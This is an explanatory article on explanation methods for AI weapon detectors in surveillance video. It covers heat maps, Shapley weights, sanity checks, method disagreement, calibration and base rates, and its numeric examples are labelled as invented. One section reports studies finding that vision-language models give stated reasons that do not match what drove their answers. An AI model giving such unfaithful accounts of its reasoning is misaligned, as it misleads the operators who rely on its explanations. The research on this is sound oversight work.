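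Movement needs a different test. An engineer could repeat one frame for the length of the clip, which keeps the people in view but removes the motion. If the score for "fight" drops sharply, the motion was the key input. Some inputs can't be located in the image. When an anomaly detector flags a man standing still, the reason may be how long he stood there, and the operator could not learn that from a coloured patch on his silhouette.

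*A systematic benchmarking of XAI methods for weapon recognition for video surveillance* (AlSuwaidi, Kurugollu and colleagues, 2026) tests heat maps on a classifier that recognizes weapons in surveillance video. The classifier uses one network to extract features from each frame and another, an LSTM, to learn how those features change over time. The benchmark covers Grad-CAM and two related methods, Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM. Grad-CAM++ averages the gradients differently, giving more weight to places where a unit raises the score. Eigen-CAM maps the dominant pattern in a layer's outputs without using the label, so its map would be the same for "handgun" as for "phone".

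AlSuwaidi and colleagues report that Grad-CAM++ performed best in both "computability and interpretability". The abstract defines neither term and gives no figures, so the ranking is of little use to a buyer. It also describes the maps as showing regions of the picture, which would leave out the timing that the LSTM was meant to capture.

### What a weight is

Some models can be explained without a special method, by reading their weights. In a linear model the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the size of each weight shows how important its pixel is, as Simonyan and colleagues point out. The small edge-detecting unit described earlier, with −1 down its left column and +1 down its right, can be read the same way as long as its sum is positive.

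Even for this unit, how much each side contributed depends on the reference input, the neutral picture against which an attribution measures influence. The unit's sum of 540 came from a brightness of 20 on the left and 200 on the right. With a black patch as the reference, the right column contributed 3 × 200 = 600 and the left column −3 × 20 = −60. With an even grey of 110, each side contributed 270, because the left is 90 darker than the grey and the right is 90 lighter. Both pairs of contributions are correct and add up to 540.

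In a deep network, no parameter gives the importance of a pixel, because the effect of each pixel depends on the others. Simonyan and colleagues therefore approximate the network with a linear model that holds only near one picture:

score ≈ w · picture + b

The weights w are the gradients at that picture. They change with the picture, so they apply only to this approximation, not to the network in general. Other methods calculate the weights differently and get different values.

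### Dividing up the invented score

Suppose an engineer divides the crisps frame into three parts: the object, the student's posture (including the hand) and the background. The engineer covers the parts with flat grey in every combination and records the score for "handgun":

| Visible parts | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| Object | 0.55 |
| Posture | 0.15 |
| Background | 0.05 |
| Object and posture | 0.85 |
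| Object and background | 0.61 |
| Posture and background | 0.22 |
| All three | 0.87 |

Covering only the object lowers the score from 0.87 to 0.22, a drop of 0.65. Covering only the posture lowers it by 0.26, and covering only the background lowers it by 0.02. These drops add up to 0.93, although the whole picture scores only 0.82 more than the fully covered one. The total is higher because occlusion counts some of the parts' joint effect more than once. The object alone adds 0.50 and the posture alone adds 0.10, but together they add 0.80.

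The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides a joint result without counting anything twice. It adds the parts one by one in every possible order, records how much each part raises the score when it arrives, and takes the average. For n parts, the weight of part i is

φ_i = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where S runs through every group of parts that leaves out i, |S| is the number of parts in the group, and v is the score with only that group visible. Three parts have six possible orders:

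| Order of arrival | Object | Posture | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object, posture, background | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Object, background, posture | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Posture, object, background | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Posture, background, object | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Background, object, posture | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Background, posture, object | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Average (Shapley weight) | 0.593 | 0.198 | 0.028 |

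Before rounding, the averages add up to exactly 0.82, the difference between 0.87 and 0.05. The object counted about three times as much as the posture, and the background hardly counted.

The calculation needs eight scores for three parts but more than a million for 20, so practical tools estimate the values from a sample. SHAP is the best-known family of such tools. One member, KernelSHAP, did badly in tests by Chockler and colleagues. Following its ranking, they had to restore an average of 67 per cent of an ImageNet picture before the ResNet50 network gave the original label again.

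LIME takes another route. It hides random clumps of similar pixels, records the scores, and fits a linear model that predicts the score from which clumps are visible. If all eight scores in the example count equally, the best fit is

score ≈ −0.005 + 0.603 × object + 0.208 × posture + 0.038 × background

where each part is 1 if visible and 0 if covered. The formula predicts 0.84 for the full picture and 0.60 for the object alone, when the detector actually gave 0.87 and 0.55. A sum of separate effects cannot reproduce a joint one. In normal use, LIME gives more influence to copies that resemble the original, which would shift these numbers. It also depends on how the clumps are drawn. If one clump joined the bag to the fingers, LIME could not say which of them mattered.

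Integrated gradients deals with the problem of the black patch, whose gradient was zero although it had raised the score. The method fades the picture in from the reference input in small steps and calculates the gradients at each step. The weight of pixel i is

(x_i − r_i) × average of ∂score / ∂x_i along the way

where x_i is the pixel's value in the picture and r_i is its value in the reference input. Partway through the fade, the patch is still grey and getting darker still raises the score, so the patch receives its share. With enough steps, these weights also add up to the gap between the two scores.

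Four of the methods can use the eight scores directly:

| Method | Object | Posture | Background | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering one part | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| Shapley value | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.82 |
| Linear fit (as in LIME) | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.85 |
| RISE | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 1.68 |

RISE gives the background 0.44 because it averages the scores of all copies in which the background was visible, and most of those copies also showed the object or the posture. This is harmless in a heat map, which shows only the ranking, but "background 0.44" printed beside an alert would mislead the operator. All four methods rank the parts the same way here, though they can disagree on real pictures.

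ReX would leave out the weights. If "sufficient" means keeping the score above the 0.80 threshold, the object and the posture are sufficient together, with a score of 0.85, and no other pair is. An operator could read in a few seconds that the alert required both the object and how the student held it.

### Choosing what to cover with

These weights assume a flat grey cover. The engineer could blur the hidden parts instead, and a blurred bag of crisps is still a dark shape in a hand. Suppose the blurred versions score 0.30 with nothing sharp, 0.62 with only the object sharp, 0.66 with only the posture and 0.31 with only the background. The pairs score 0.86 for object and posture, 0.66 for object and background, and 0.70 for posture and background. The full picture still scores 0.87. The Shapley weights then change as follows:

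| Cover | Object | Posture | Background | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat grey | 0.593 | 0.198 | 0.028 | 0.82 |
| Blur | 0.255 | 0.295 | 0.020 | 0.57 |

When the cover is a blur instead of solid grey, the posture counts more than the object, even though the detector and the picture are the same. Both sets of weights are valid. The grey cover measures what the object adds compared with no object at all, while the blur measures what the object's fine detail adds to a vague dark shape. At Kenwood, where accounts differ over whether the bag or the hand set off the alert, an investigator might have found support for either account by choosing which cover to use. The sufficient pair is the same with either cover, because only the object and posture together pass 0.80.

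Software often makes this choice without showing it to the user. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) points out that if RISE applies its masks after the usual preparation of the picture, it implicitly uses one constant colour as its reference input. A cover can also add false evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may mistake an oval piece of a picture on a plain background for a balloon. Similarly, an angular grey patch in a closed hand could look like a gun, so covering the bag would barely lower the score. A vendor that prints weights on an alert should therefore state which cover produced them.

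### Access and cost

The choice of method also depends on what the vendor will reveal. These are the costs reported for a single picture:

| Method | What it needs from the system | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Scores for altered pictures | 441 runs |
| RISE | Scores for altered pictures | 4,000 to 8,000 runs; about 10 seconds |
| D-RISE | Boxes and their scores | 5,000 runs; 70 to 170 seconds |
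| LIME | Scores for altered pictures | About 4 seconds |
| ReX | Labels for altered pictures | About 6 seconds |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | About 3 seconds |
| Gradient map | Gradients | One backward pass |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients and outputs of a late layer | Almost nothing beyond the original run |

The D-RISE times come from older hardware. The times for the other methods come from Chockler and colleagues, who ran them all on the same machine.

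A police force that owns a sealed product can use the first five methods without the vendor's help if it can submit its own pictures and see the results. If the product shows only whether it raised an alert, there are no scores to compare, and occlusion can find only the parts of a picture whose removal cancels the alert. ReX would still work, because it only checks whether the result stayed the same. Grad-CAM is the obvious candidate for explanations that appear while the operator is deciding, but the vendor must build it in. *ODExAI* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao, 2026) describes explanation methods for object detectors as being at an early stage, with no established standards for evaluating them.

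### A correct list and a false alert

Suppose the crisps alert reaches the operator with this line: "Object 0.593, posture 0.198, background 0.028." Every number is correct for the grey cover, but the student is holding a bag of crisps. The weights describe how the score was produced. They would look much the same for a real handgun with the same score, so the operator cannot use them to tell a handgun from a bag of crisps.

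Operators can also easily misread "Object 0.593" as a 59 per cent chance that the object is a gun, or as the system's confidence in the alert, when it is neither. A heat map with its strongest colour on the bag may look like confirmation, but it only marks the place the operator has to check.

The labels used to train a detector limit how well an explanation can account for its mistakes. The weapon detector in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) has a single label, "weapon", for firearms, blades and blunt objects. Its developers included pictures of smartphones, banknotes, wallets and cards in the training set but deleted the labels for these objects, so that the detector would learn not to report them. Bags of snacks were not among these objects. Because the detector has no score for "phone", an explanation of an alert can compare "weapon"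 with no weapon, but cannot show why the score favoured a weapon over a phone.

### Weights on named concepts

In the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) argues that attribution methods fall short because they show where the relevant part of an image is but not what the network detects there. If a heatmap highlights a crisps bag, the network could have responded to the fold, the shine or the dark print. Concept-based methods assign the weight to a named concept, such as "barrel".

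A concept bottleneck model has this built in. *xAI-CV* (2025), a survey, counts such models among the four main families of explanation methods for images, alongside heat maps, methods that compare a picture with typical examples, and hybrids. The network first scores a list of named concepts and then works out the label from those scores alone, often with a linear model. An invented version for the crisps alert might calculate

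z = 4.0 × barrel + 3.0 × trigger guard + 1.0 × closed hand − 2.5

With concept scores of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9, z is 3.2 + 0.3 + 0.9 − 2.5 = 1.90, which again gives a score of 0.87. The operator can read the weights directly, as in any linear model, and can also check the concept scores against the picture. If the operator sees no barrel and changes its score from 0.8 to 0, z falls to −1.3 and the alert score to 0.21. The operator can't correct a weight of 0.593 on "object" in this way.

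The concept scores are still hard to explain because a deep network produces them. The 0.8 for "barrel" may be a response to any dark straight edge, despite the name. The developers also have to choose the concepts in advance and, in the usual approach, label them in the training pictures, so they can't simply add this structure to a finished detector.

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) works on an existing network. An engineer collects pictures that show a concept, such as gun barrels, and a set of random pictures, then trains a simple linear classifier to distinguish the two sets using the outputs of one layer. The classifier gives a direction in that layer that represents "barrel". For many pictures of handguns, the engineer then checks whether moving the layer's outputs slightly in that direction would raise the "handgun" score. If it would for 90 of 100 pictures, the TCAV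 score is 0.9. This score describes the "handgun" label across many pictures and doesn't explain any single alert.

Both approaches test only the concepts that someone thought of, so they miss crinkled foil if nobody suspects it and collects pictures of it. Fel's CRAFT method instead extracts concepts from the network automatically and estimates how important each one is, though a person still has to look at examples and name the concepts. Fel also shows that CRAFT and similar methods implicitly use attribution to estimate importance, so the weight on "foil" depends on the choice of method, just as a pixel's weight does.

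## Whether the listed inputs really caused the alert

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the system's output, and plausible if it looks right to the person reading it. If the student's sleeve raised the crisps alert's score the most, a heat map with its strongest colour on the sleeve would be faithful, though many operators would assume the map was broken. A map with its strongest colour on the bag would be plausible but wrong.

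An operator can tell by looking at the map whether it is plausible, but not whether it is faithful, meaning that the network used the pixels the map marks. Checking faithfulness requires an experiment on the network.

### A heat map from a network that has learned nothing

A misleading heat map is hardest to spot when it highlights the object but would look the same if the network were untrained. An untrained network has random parameters and cannot tell a gun from a bag. If its heat map matches the trained network's, the map shows nothing about what the trained network learned.

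In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues built two tests on this idea. In the first, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from last to first, and compared the heat map at each stage with the original. This took 17 stages on Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network on them. The new network memorised more than 95 per cent of the wrong labels but could only guess on new pictures. In both tests, a method that shows what a network has learned should produce a map very different from the original network's.

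| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradient map | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Failed |
| Integrated gradients | Mixed |
| Gradient times input | Mixed |

Guided backpropagation traces gradients back through the layers but drops the negative ones, which makes cleaner pictures. Its maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were given random parameters. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies these maps by Grad-CAM's, also failed this test, so a buyer needs to know which version of Grad-CAM a product uses.

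With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several stages, although the positive and negative values had been scrambled. The method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its difference from the reference input, so the outline can remain visible even when the gradients are random. A person comparing the two maps could easily think they matched.

Outlines can also appear without this multiplication, as Adebayo and colleagues showed with a one-layer network. Copies of a single three-by-three unit cover the picture, and the score is the sum of their outputs. If the unit is the edge unit described earlier, with −1 down its left column and +1 down its right, and the picture is dark on the left and bright on the right, only the copies that straddle the boundary are active. The gradient of the score is then −3 for pixels in the two columns on the dark side of the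 boundary, +3 in the two columns on the bright side, and 0 everywhere else, so the heat map shows a stripe four pixels wide along the edge. With random parameters the numbers would change, but evenly lit areas would still share one value, so any contrast in the map would lie along edges.

Some heat maps look very similar to the output of an ordinary edge detector, which involves no training and no classifier. A bag of crisps has strong edges against a dark jacket, so a clear outline of the bag in a heat map is weak evidence that the network responded to it.

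A map can pass the tests by changing when the network changes and still mark the wrong pixels. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls passing a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet.

### The dispute over the test

Failing the test may not prove much either. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of pictures influenced the results. In MNIST, one of the collections that Adebayo and colleagues used, each picture contains only a single handwritten digit. A random network may respond to the digit, and a correct map of the trained network would mark it as well, so the two maps would match even if the method were sound.

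Yona and Greenfeld therefore made pictures for which they knew what a correct map should show. In one experiment they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group. Guided backpropagation marked only the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for a random network. It had failed the original test but passed with these pictures, as did the plain gradient. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, and suggest asking which method works best for a given task.

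The evidence for this objection is mainly a set of example maps, but the objection matters for cameras. A full frame from a school camera contains several objects, like the paired photographs, while a picture cropped to the detector's box has one object in the middle, like an MNIST digit. A vendor should therefore run the test on its own detector and footage, which requires only a copy of the network with random parameters.

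*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) discussed the criticism of randomising parameters from the last layer down, but researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier and found that the maps changed greatly when the parameters were randomised.

An older alternative is to remove pixels and retrain, which *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) used alongside the randomisation test. Researchers take every training picture, delete the pixels that its heat map ranks highest, and train a new classifier on what remains. If its accuracy falls steeply, the deleted pixels were important for the task. But the new classifier may rely on different pixels from the old one, and a police force with a sealed product has neither the training pictures nor the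 means to retrain.

### Europol's banana and four maps of one picture

Zocholl and colleagues, the Europol researchers, show a banana that a classifier mistook for a handgun. Their heat map comes from VarGrad, which adds random noise to many copies of the picture, makes a map of each and marks the pixels whose values vary most across the maps. They present the marked areas as a way for an investigator to find out why the classifier went wrong.

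If an explanation map highlights something meaningless, the fault may lie in the network, the explanation method or both. Suppose a classifier mistakes a banana for a handgun, and the map marks part of the banana. An engineer could paint over that part and run the classifier again. If the "handgun" score barely changed, either the map marked the wrong place or the network had enough evidence elsewhere in the image.

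In their other illustration, Zocholl and colleagues apply four explanation methods to the same picture, network and output. Guided backpropagation and SquareGrad trace the output back through the network, while RISE and occlusion hide parts of the picture. The four resulting maps clearly differ, even between methods that take the same general approach. Zocholl and colleagues call the finding anecdotal, but they describe disagreement between methods as the major obstacle to using explanations in practice.

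Different maps can all be accurate answers to different questions, as with the weights for the crisps. But an operator who sees only one map cannot tell that another method would have coloured a different part of the picture.

### How far the methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 21 had often seen two methods explain the same output differently. They cared less about the exact weights, which aren't comparable between methods, than about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each had a positive or negative effect.

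Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures, four of which can compare the two sets of Shapley weights for the crisps alert. The order was object, posture, background with a flat grey cover, and using a blur instead swapped the first two.

| Measure | What it compares | Result for the crisps |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement, top two | Share of the top inputs in common | 1 |
| Rank agreement, top two | Share in common and in the same position | 0 |
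| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs in the same order | 0.67 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the full rankings, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |

The other two measures also check whether each weight has the same sign. A vendor could truthfully report perfect agreement by choosing the measure in the first row, even though the two rankings differ on which input mattered most.

On 1,449 photographs, Krishna and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP when both methods used the same ready-made regions of each picture. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the picture, gave practically unrelated rankings of individual pixels, with a correlation of 0.001.

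The high figure is less reassuring than it looks, because LIME and KernelSHAP both hide regions and fit a linear model to the resulting scores. Their results are therefore likely to be similar, and they could share the same errors. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to the network's training objectives. This could keep operators from seeing contradictory maps, but agreement alone would not make the maps faithful.

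Krishna and colleagues studied how people choose between conflicting explanations by showing pairs of them to 25 participants from universities and companies. The explanations were for a network that predicts from only seven inputs whether a criminal defendant is high risk, so the task was much simpler than reading a heat map. About a third of the reasons participants gave concerned a method's theory or how recently it had appeared. Nearly as many concerned how well an explanation matched their intuition, which amounts to choosing by plausibility. An operator who chose between heat maps by intuition would pick the one that coloured the bag.

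Fourteen participants said they met such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules, such as a favourite method, and five had no way to resolve them. Only two proposed using a measure such as fidelity to the model. Krishna and colleagues' headline finding, that 86 per cent of practitioners use arbitrary rules or do not know what to do, is therefore based on 12 of 14 people.

### An impossibility theorem

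Better methods might be expected to settle these disagreements, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on what some weights can reveal. Their theorem has four premises:

1. The weights add up to the score for the picture minus the score for the reference input, or the average score if there are several reference inputs. This property is called completeness.
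2. If a model simply adds up separate effects, the weight of each input depends only on its own effect. This is linearity.
3. The reference input lies outside the small range of changes that the user is asking about. A black reference picture usually does.
4. The model may be any member of a rich family, whose scores can bend freely outside that range. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size qualify.

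SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy the first two premises. The theorem concerns what would happen to the score if an input changed slightly, for instance whether darkening one patch would raise the "handgun" score, lower it, or leave it unchanged.

Suppose someone uses the weights to decide whether the score is sensitive to the patch. The rule's sensitivity is its chance of detecting an effect that exists, and its specificity is its chance of correctly reporting that there is none, both taken for the worst-case model. For any rule that uses only the weights,

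sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "yes" gives 1 + 0. The weights cannot guarantee anything better.

Two invented detectors show how this happens. Each scores a picture by the darkness of a single patch, from 0 to 1. The patch has a darkness of 0 in the reference input and 0.8 in the picture.

| Darkness | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
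| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 (the picture) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.83 |

The patch has a weight of 0.87 − 0.05 = 0.82 in both detectors, but darkening it further raises detector A's score and lowers detector B's. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that, for any weight and any behaviour on slightly altered versions of the picture, some model in the family has both.

The weight of 0.82 still correctly describes the change from the reference input to the picture. The theorem shows only that the weight does not determine how the detector responds to small changes in the picture. The theorem is also a worst-case result, and a real detector could be better behaved than the models in the proof.

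Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, ten for each dataset. On three collections of small images, SHAP, integrated gradients, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME all did little better than guessing. On tables of data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. The image experiments tested single pixels, whereas an operator wants to know about a bag or a hand. The theorem extends to groups of inputs, but the experiments do not show how well the methods would do on them.

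The theorem does not apply to linear models, because their weights describe their behaviour correctly everywhere. It also does not apply to the plain gradient for very small changes, because the gradient measures the effect of such changes. It does not cover occlusion or Grad-CAM either, because their weights need not add up to the change in score, but these methods may still be unreliable.

A related preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), argues that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the inputs tend to vary together. A gun and the hand holding it vary together in training pictures. The proof relies on there being equally good models that rank the inputs differently. Software has checked the proof's logic, but that check cannot show whether a particular gun detector meets the proof's assumptions.

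### Asking the detector directly

Bilodeau and colleagues' own answer to their theorem is to define the question first and then test it by running the model many times. For one input, they show that n random trials detect an effect with a probability of

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))^n

Here δ is how far the input may change, ε is the smallest change in score worth detecting, and L is the steepest rate at which the score can change. Suppose L is 1 and we test whether a 5 per cent change in one pixel can move the score by more than 1 per cent. A single trial has a 0.4 chance of detecting the effect, so five trials detect it with a probability of 0.92. For ten pixels at once, the chance per trial falls to about 0.4^10, or 0.0001, and reaching a similar probability takes roughly 20,000 trials. A detector whose score can change more steeply would need more trials.

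Operators usually want to know whether the system would have raised the alert if the student had been holding something else. An engineer could film a volunteer in the same place and pose, 20 times with the bag of crisps, 20 times with a phone and 20 times with an empty hand. If 18 of the empty-handed clips raised an alert, the posture would be enough to trigger the alert without the bag, regardless of what a heat map highlighted. Such a test could have helped decide between the conflicting accounts of the Kenwood alert.

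The best defence of heat maps is that they can help testers choose which part of the picture to change, and repeated tests can then show whether that part affected the alert. A method that often helps in this way for one detector is worth having, even if no theorem guarantees its weights. But the tests take longer than a minute, so someone has to run them before the system goes into use or after an alert has gone wrong.

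### When the reason is a sentence

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in text. It could attach a reason to the crisps alert, such as "The student is holding a dark object with a short barrel and a trigger guard." This is easier to read than a heat map, but Zocholl and colleagues, although they prefer natural language, warn that the person overseeing a system may accept "correct sounding verbal explanations" without challenge.

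Whether the explanation could report the cause of the alert depends first on which network raised the alert. If a gun detector produced the score and a separate vision-language model wrote the explanation, that model had no access to the detector's calculation and could only describe the picture. If it also received the label "handgun", it might mention a barrel because guns have barrels. A single model that both raises the alert and explains it could in principle report the actual cause, but it could also produce a convincing explanation through a different calculation from the one that led to the alert.

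*Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) tests such a sentence by changing what it mentions in the image. For the crisps alert, the software would pick out "short barrel" and "trigger guard", use an image generator to edit each one out, and run the model again. If the model's answer was still "handgun" after the trigger guard was removed, and its explanation still mentioned one, the sentence would fail the test.

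Ding and colleagues found substantial gaps between the stated reasons and what affected the answers on 120 questions about general pictures. Their test is imperfect because the image generator can alter more than the intended object, and a language model helps judge the results. Like occlusion, the test can also miss a real cause if either of two features would be enough on its own.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) compared eight models on two sets of picture questions. Its main faithfulness score, which is not a percentage of true explanations, ranged from 0.20 to 0.32 when the models answered first and explained afterwards. When they wrote out their reasoning before answering, the score ranged from 0.09 to 0.22 and was lower in all 16 comparisons. This is surprising, because reasoning that comes first can at least influence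 the answer. The results don't support the idea that a system becomes more transparent by showing its reasoning step by step.

The choice of test also changes the impression a buyer would get. In the same study, a simpler consistency test gave two of the models 0.954 and 0.957 on one set of questions when they wrote their reasons after answering. Both scores are high, and they hardly distinguish the two models.

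Even a good result on such tests has limited meaning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which deals with text models, reports the objection that existing tests may measure only self-consistency. They check whether the answer and the reason fit together when the input changes, but not whether the same internal calculation produced both. Methods that train models to give more faithful reasons have the same problem, because they rely on the same kind of indirect measure.

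Some researchers are more optimistic. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) cites a paper by Mayne and colleagues from the same year whose title makes "a positive case for faithfulness" on the ground that explanations help predict a model's behaviour. By that standard, the alert's sentence about the trigger guard would be useful if it let an engineer predict which other objects would set off the system, even if it left out part of the cause. Someone would have to check those predictions on camera footage, since the picture questions in these studies are about everyday scenes.

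A sentence can also describe the picture accurately without explaining the alert. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) proposes a score called visual fidelity, which measures how well an explanation matches what is in the picture. It is meant for people who cannot see the picture. They are especially likely to rely too much on a model's explanation. A police officer who hears an alert over the radio cannot see the picture either. A visual fidelity check could catch a sentence that wrongly describes a trigger guard on a bag of crisps. But "A student is holding a small, dark, shiny object" would pass whether the detector had responded to the object, the hand or the sleeve.

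## How confident the system was

In the invented crisps alert, the operator's screen might show "Confidence: 87%". The students suing over the Kenwood alert claim that it carried a similar figure, 90 per cent. A number labelled "confidence" could be any of these:

- Raw score: the network's output for a label, such as 0.87 for "handgun".
- Calibrated probability: a score that an engineer has adjusted to match known outcomes, so that about 80 of every 100 pictures scored 0.80 really show a gun.
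- Face-match similarity: how closely the face on camera resembles a photograph on a watchlist, on a scale that the vendor chooses.
- Share of past alerts that proved real: a count of how earlier alerts turned out.

The operator wants to know how likely it is that the student is holding a gun. A calibrated probability estimates this, unlike the raw score or the similarity, but it is reliable only if the pictures used for calibration resemble the camera's footage, including in how often guns appear.

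### From a score to a probability

The formula that turned a z of 1.90 into a score of 0.87 is called a sigmoid, and it scores each label separately. Many classifiers use a softmax instead, which divides a total of 1 among all the labels:

score for label k = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j)

Suppose a detector with four labels has a z of 3.0 for "handgun", 0.6 for "snack packet", 0 for "phone" and −1.7 for "tool". The softmax scores are 0.87, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.01. They would still add up to 1 if the object were an umbrella, for which this detector has no label. The scores look like probabilities, but the formula doesn't take into account how often the network is right.

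The confidence scores of modern neural networks tend to be too high. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) suggest a reason in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Once a network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, training can still reduce the measured error by pushing the scores closer to 1. The network may get better at choosing labels while its scores become less accurate as probabilities. *Confidence Calibration for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2022) reports that a pedestrian detector was overconfident at every level of confidence.

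To check a detector, an engineer groups test pictures by score and counts how many in each group show a gun. These results are invented:

| Score | Pictures | Guns | Share that were guns | Gap | Score after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 100 | 53 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| 0.65 | 100 | 57 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| 0.75 | 100 | 64 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| 0.85 | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
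| 0.95 | 100 | 82 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more:

calibration error = Σ (pictures in group / all pictures) × |share correct − average score|

Here it is 0.098, so the scores are off by about ten percentage points on average. Temperature scaling, the method in the last column, divides every z by one number, T, before the sigmoid:

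calibrated score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

The engineer chooses the T that best fits the test pictures. In the invented example, a T of 2 reduces the error to below 0.01. In tests by Guo and colleagues, the method reduced the error of one 110-layer network from 16.5 to 1.3 per cent, and finding T took a fraction of a second.

Temperature scaling lowers the crisps' score from 0.87 to 0.72, but it also lowers the equivalent threshold from 0.80 to 0.67, so the system still sends the alert. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that temperature scaling keeps the ranking of predictions and changes only the confidence. The score then better reflects how often the detector is right, but the detector still can't distinguish bags from guns any better than before.

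An object detector's detection counts as correct only if both the label and the box are right. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) points out that an object the detector misses has no confidence score. A well-calibrated detector can therefore still miss many guns.

### One gun among a million people

In another invented example, one million people pass a set of cameras and one of them carries a visible gun. The detector catches 95 per cent of guns and wrongly flags 1 passer-by in 10,000. The expected number of true alerts is 0.95, and the expected number of false alarms is 999,999 / 10,000, or about 100. The share of alerts that are real is

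0.95 / (0.95 + 100) = 0.0094

or about 1 in 106. How often the thing looked for occurs is called the base rate, and changing it changes the result for the same detector:

| People with a visible gun, per million | True alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 100 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 100 | 8.7% |
| 100 | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 100 | 90% |

An alert is still strong evidence. In the first row, it raises the chance of a gun from one in a million to one in 106, which is more than 9,000 times higher. But for half the alerts to be real at that base rate, the detector could wrongly flag only about one passer-by in a million. The false-alarm rate per frame would have to be even lower, because the detector scores many frames of each person.

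The figure of 1 in 106 is an average over alerts of every score. Higher-scoring alerts may be real more often, but the score does not show how much more often. With a threshold of 0.80, every alert would show a confidence of at least 80 per cent, but fewer than one in a hundred would be real. The scores therefore can't be calibrated probabilities on these cameras, even if they were well calibrated on the test pictures, 65 per cent of which showed guns.

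Temperature scaling cannot correct this. The crisps' z is positive and stays positive whatever T is, so the score never falls below 0.5. Platt scaling, an older method, also adds a constant:

calibrated score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × z + b)))

With a at 1 and b at −6.56, the crisps' score falls from 0.87 to 0.0094. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) compares temperature scaling and Platt scaling in a test of whether regions of a picture are empty. For two object detectors, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error from 0.99 to 0.54, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.002. The gain largely disappeared when the regions changed size. A gun detector's b would likewise be right for only one base rate, and nobody knows that rate precisely for a school.

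### Alerts at Baltimore's school doors

High schools in Baltimore city, a separate district from Baltimore County, use walk-through scanners from Evolv. These are not camera classifiers, and an alert usually leads to a bag search. According to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*, the scanners in 27 schools process 14,000 entries each morning, and about 30 per cent set off an alert, or about 4,200 a day. Nearly all are for things like laptops, cans and drink containers.

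School officials said the scanners detected no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun in the current one. Ten school days would produce about 42,000 alerts, so only a tiny share can be real. The district's chief of staff argued that students may leave weapons at home because of the scanners, but counting alerts can't show whether that is true.

Camera vendors publish less. A ZeroEyes spokesperson told Undark that the company had identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns, but nobody can work out what share of its alerts are real without the number of false alarms. The inspector general did report a share for Baltimore County, where fewer than 1 per cent of camera alerts led to calls to the police, but that figure doesn't show how many alerts involved guns.

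### A face match of 0.64

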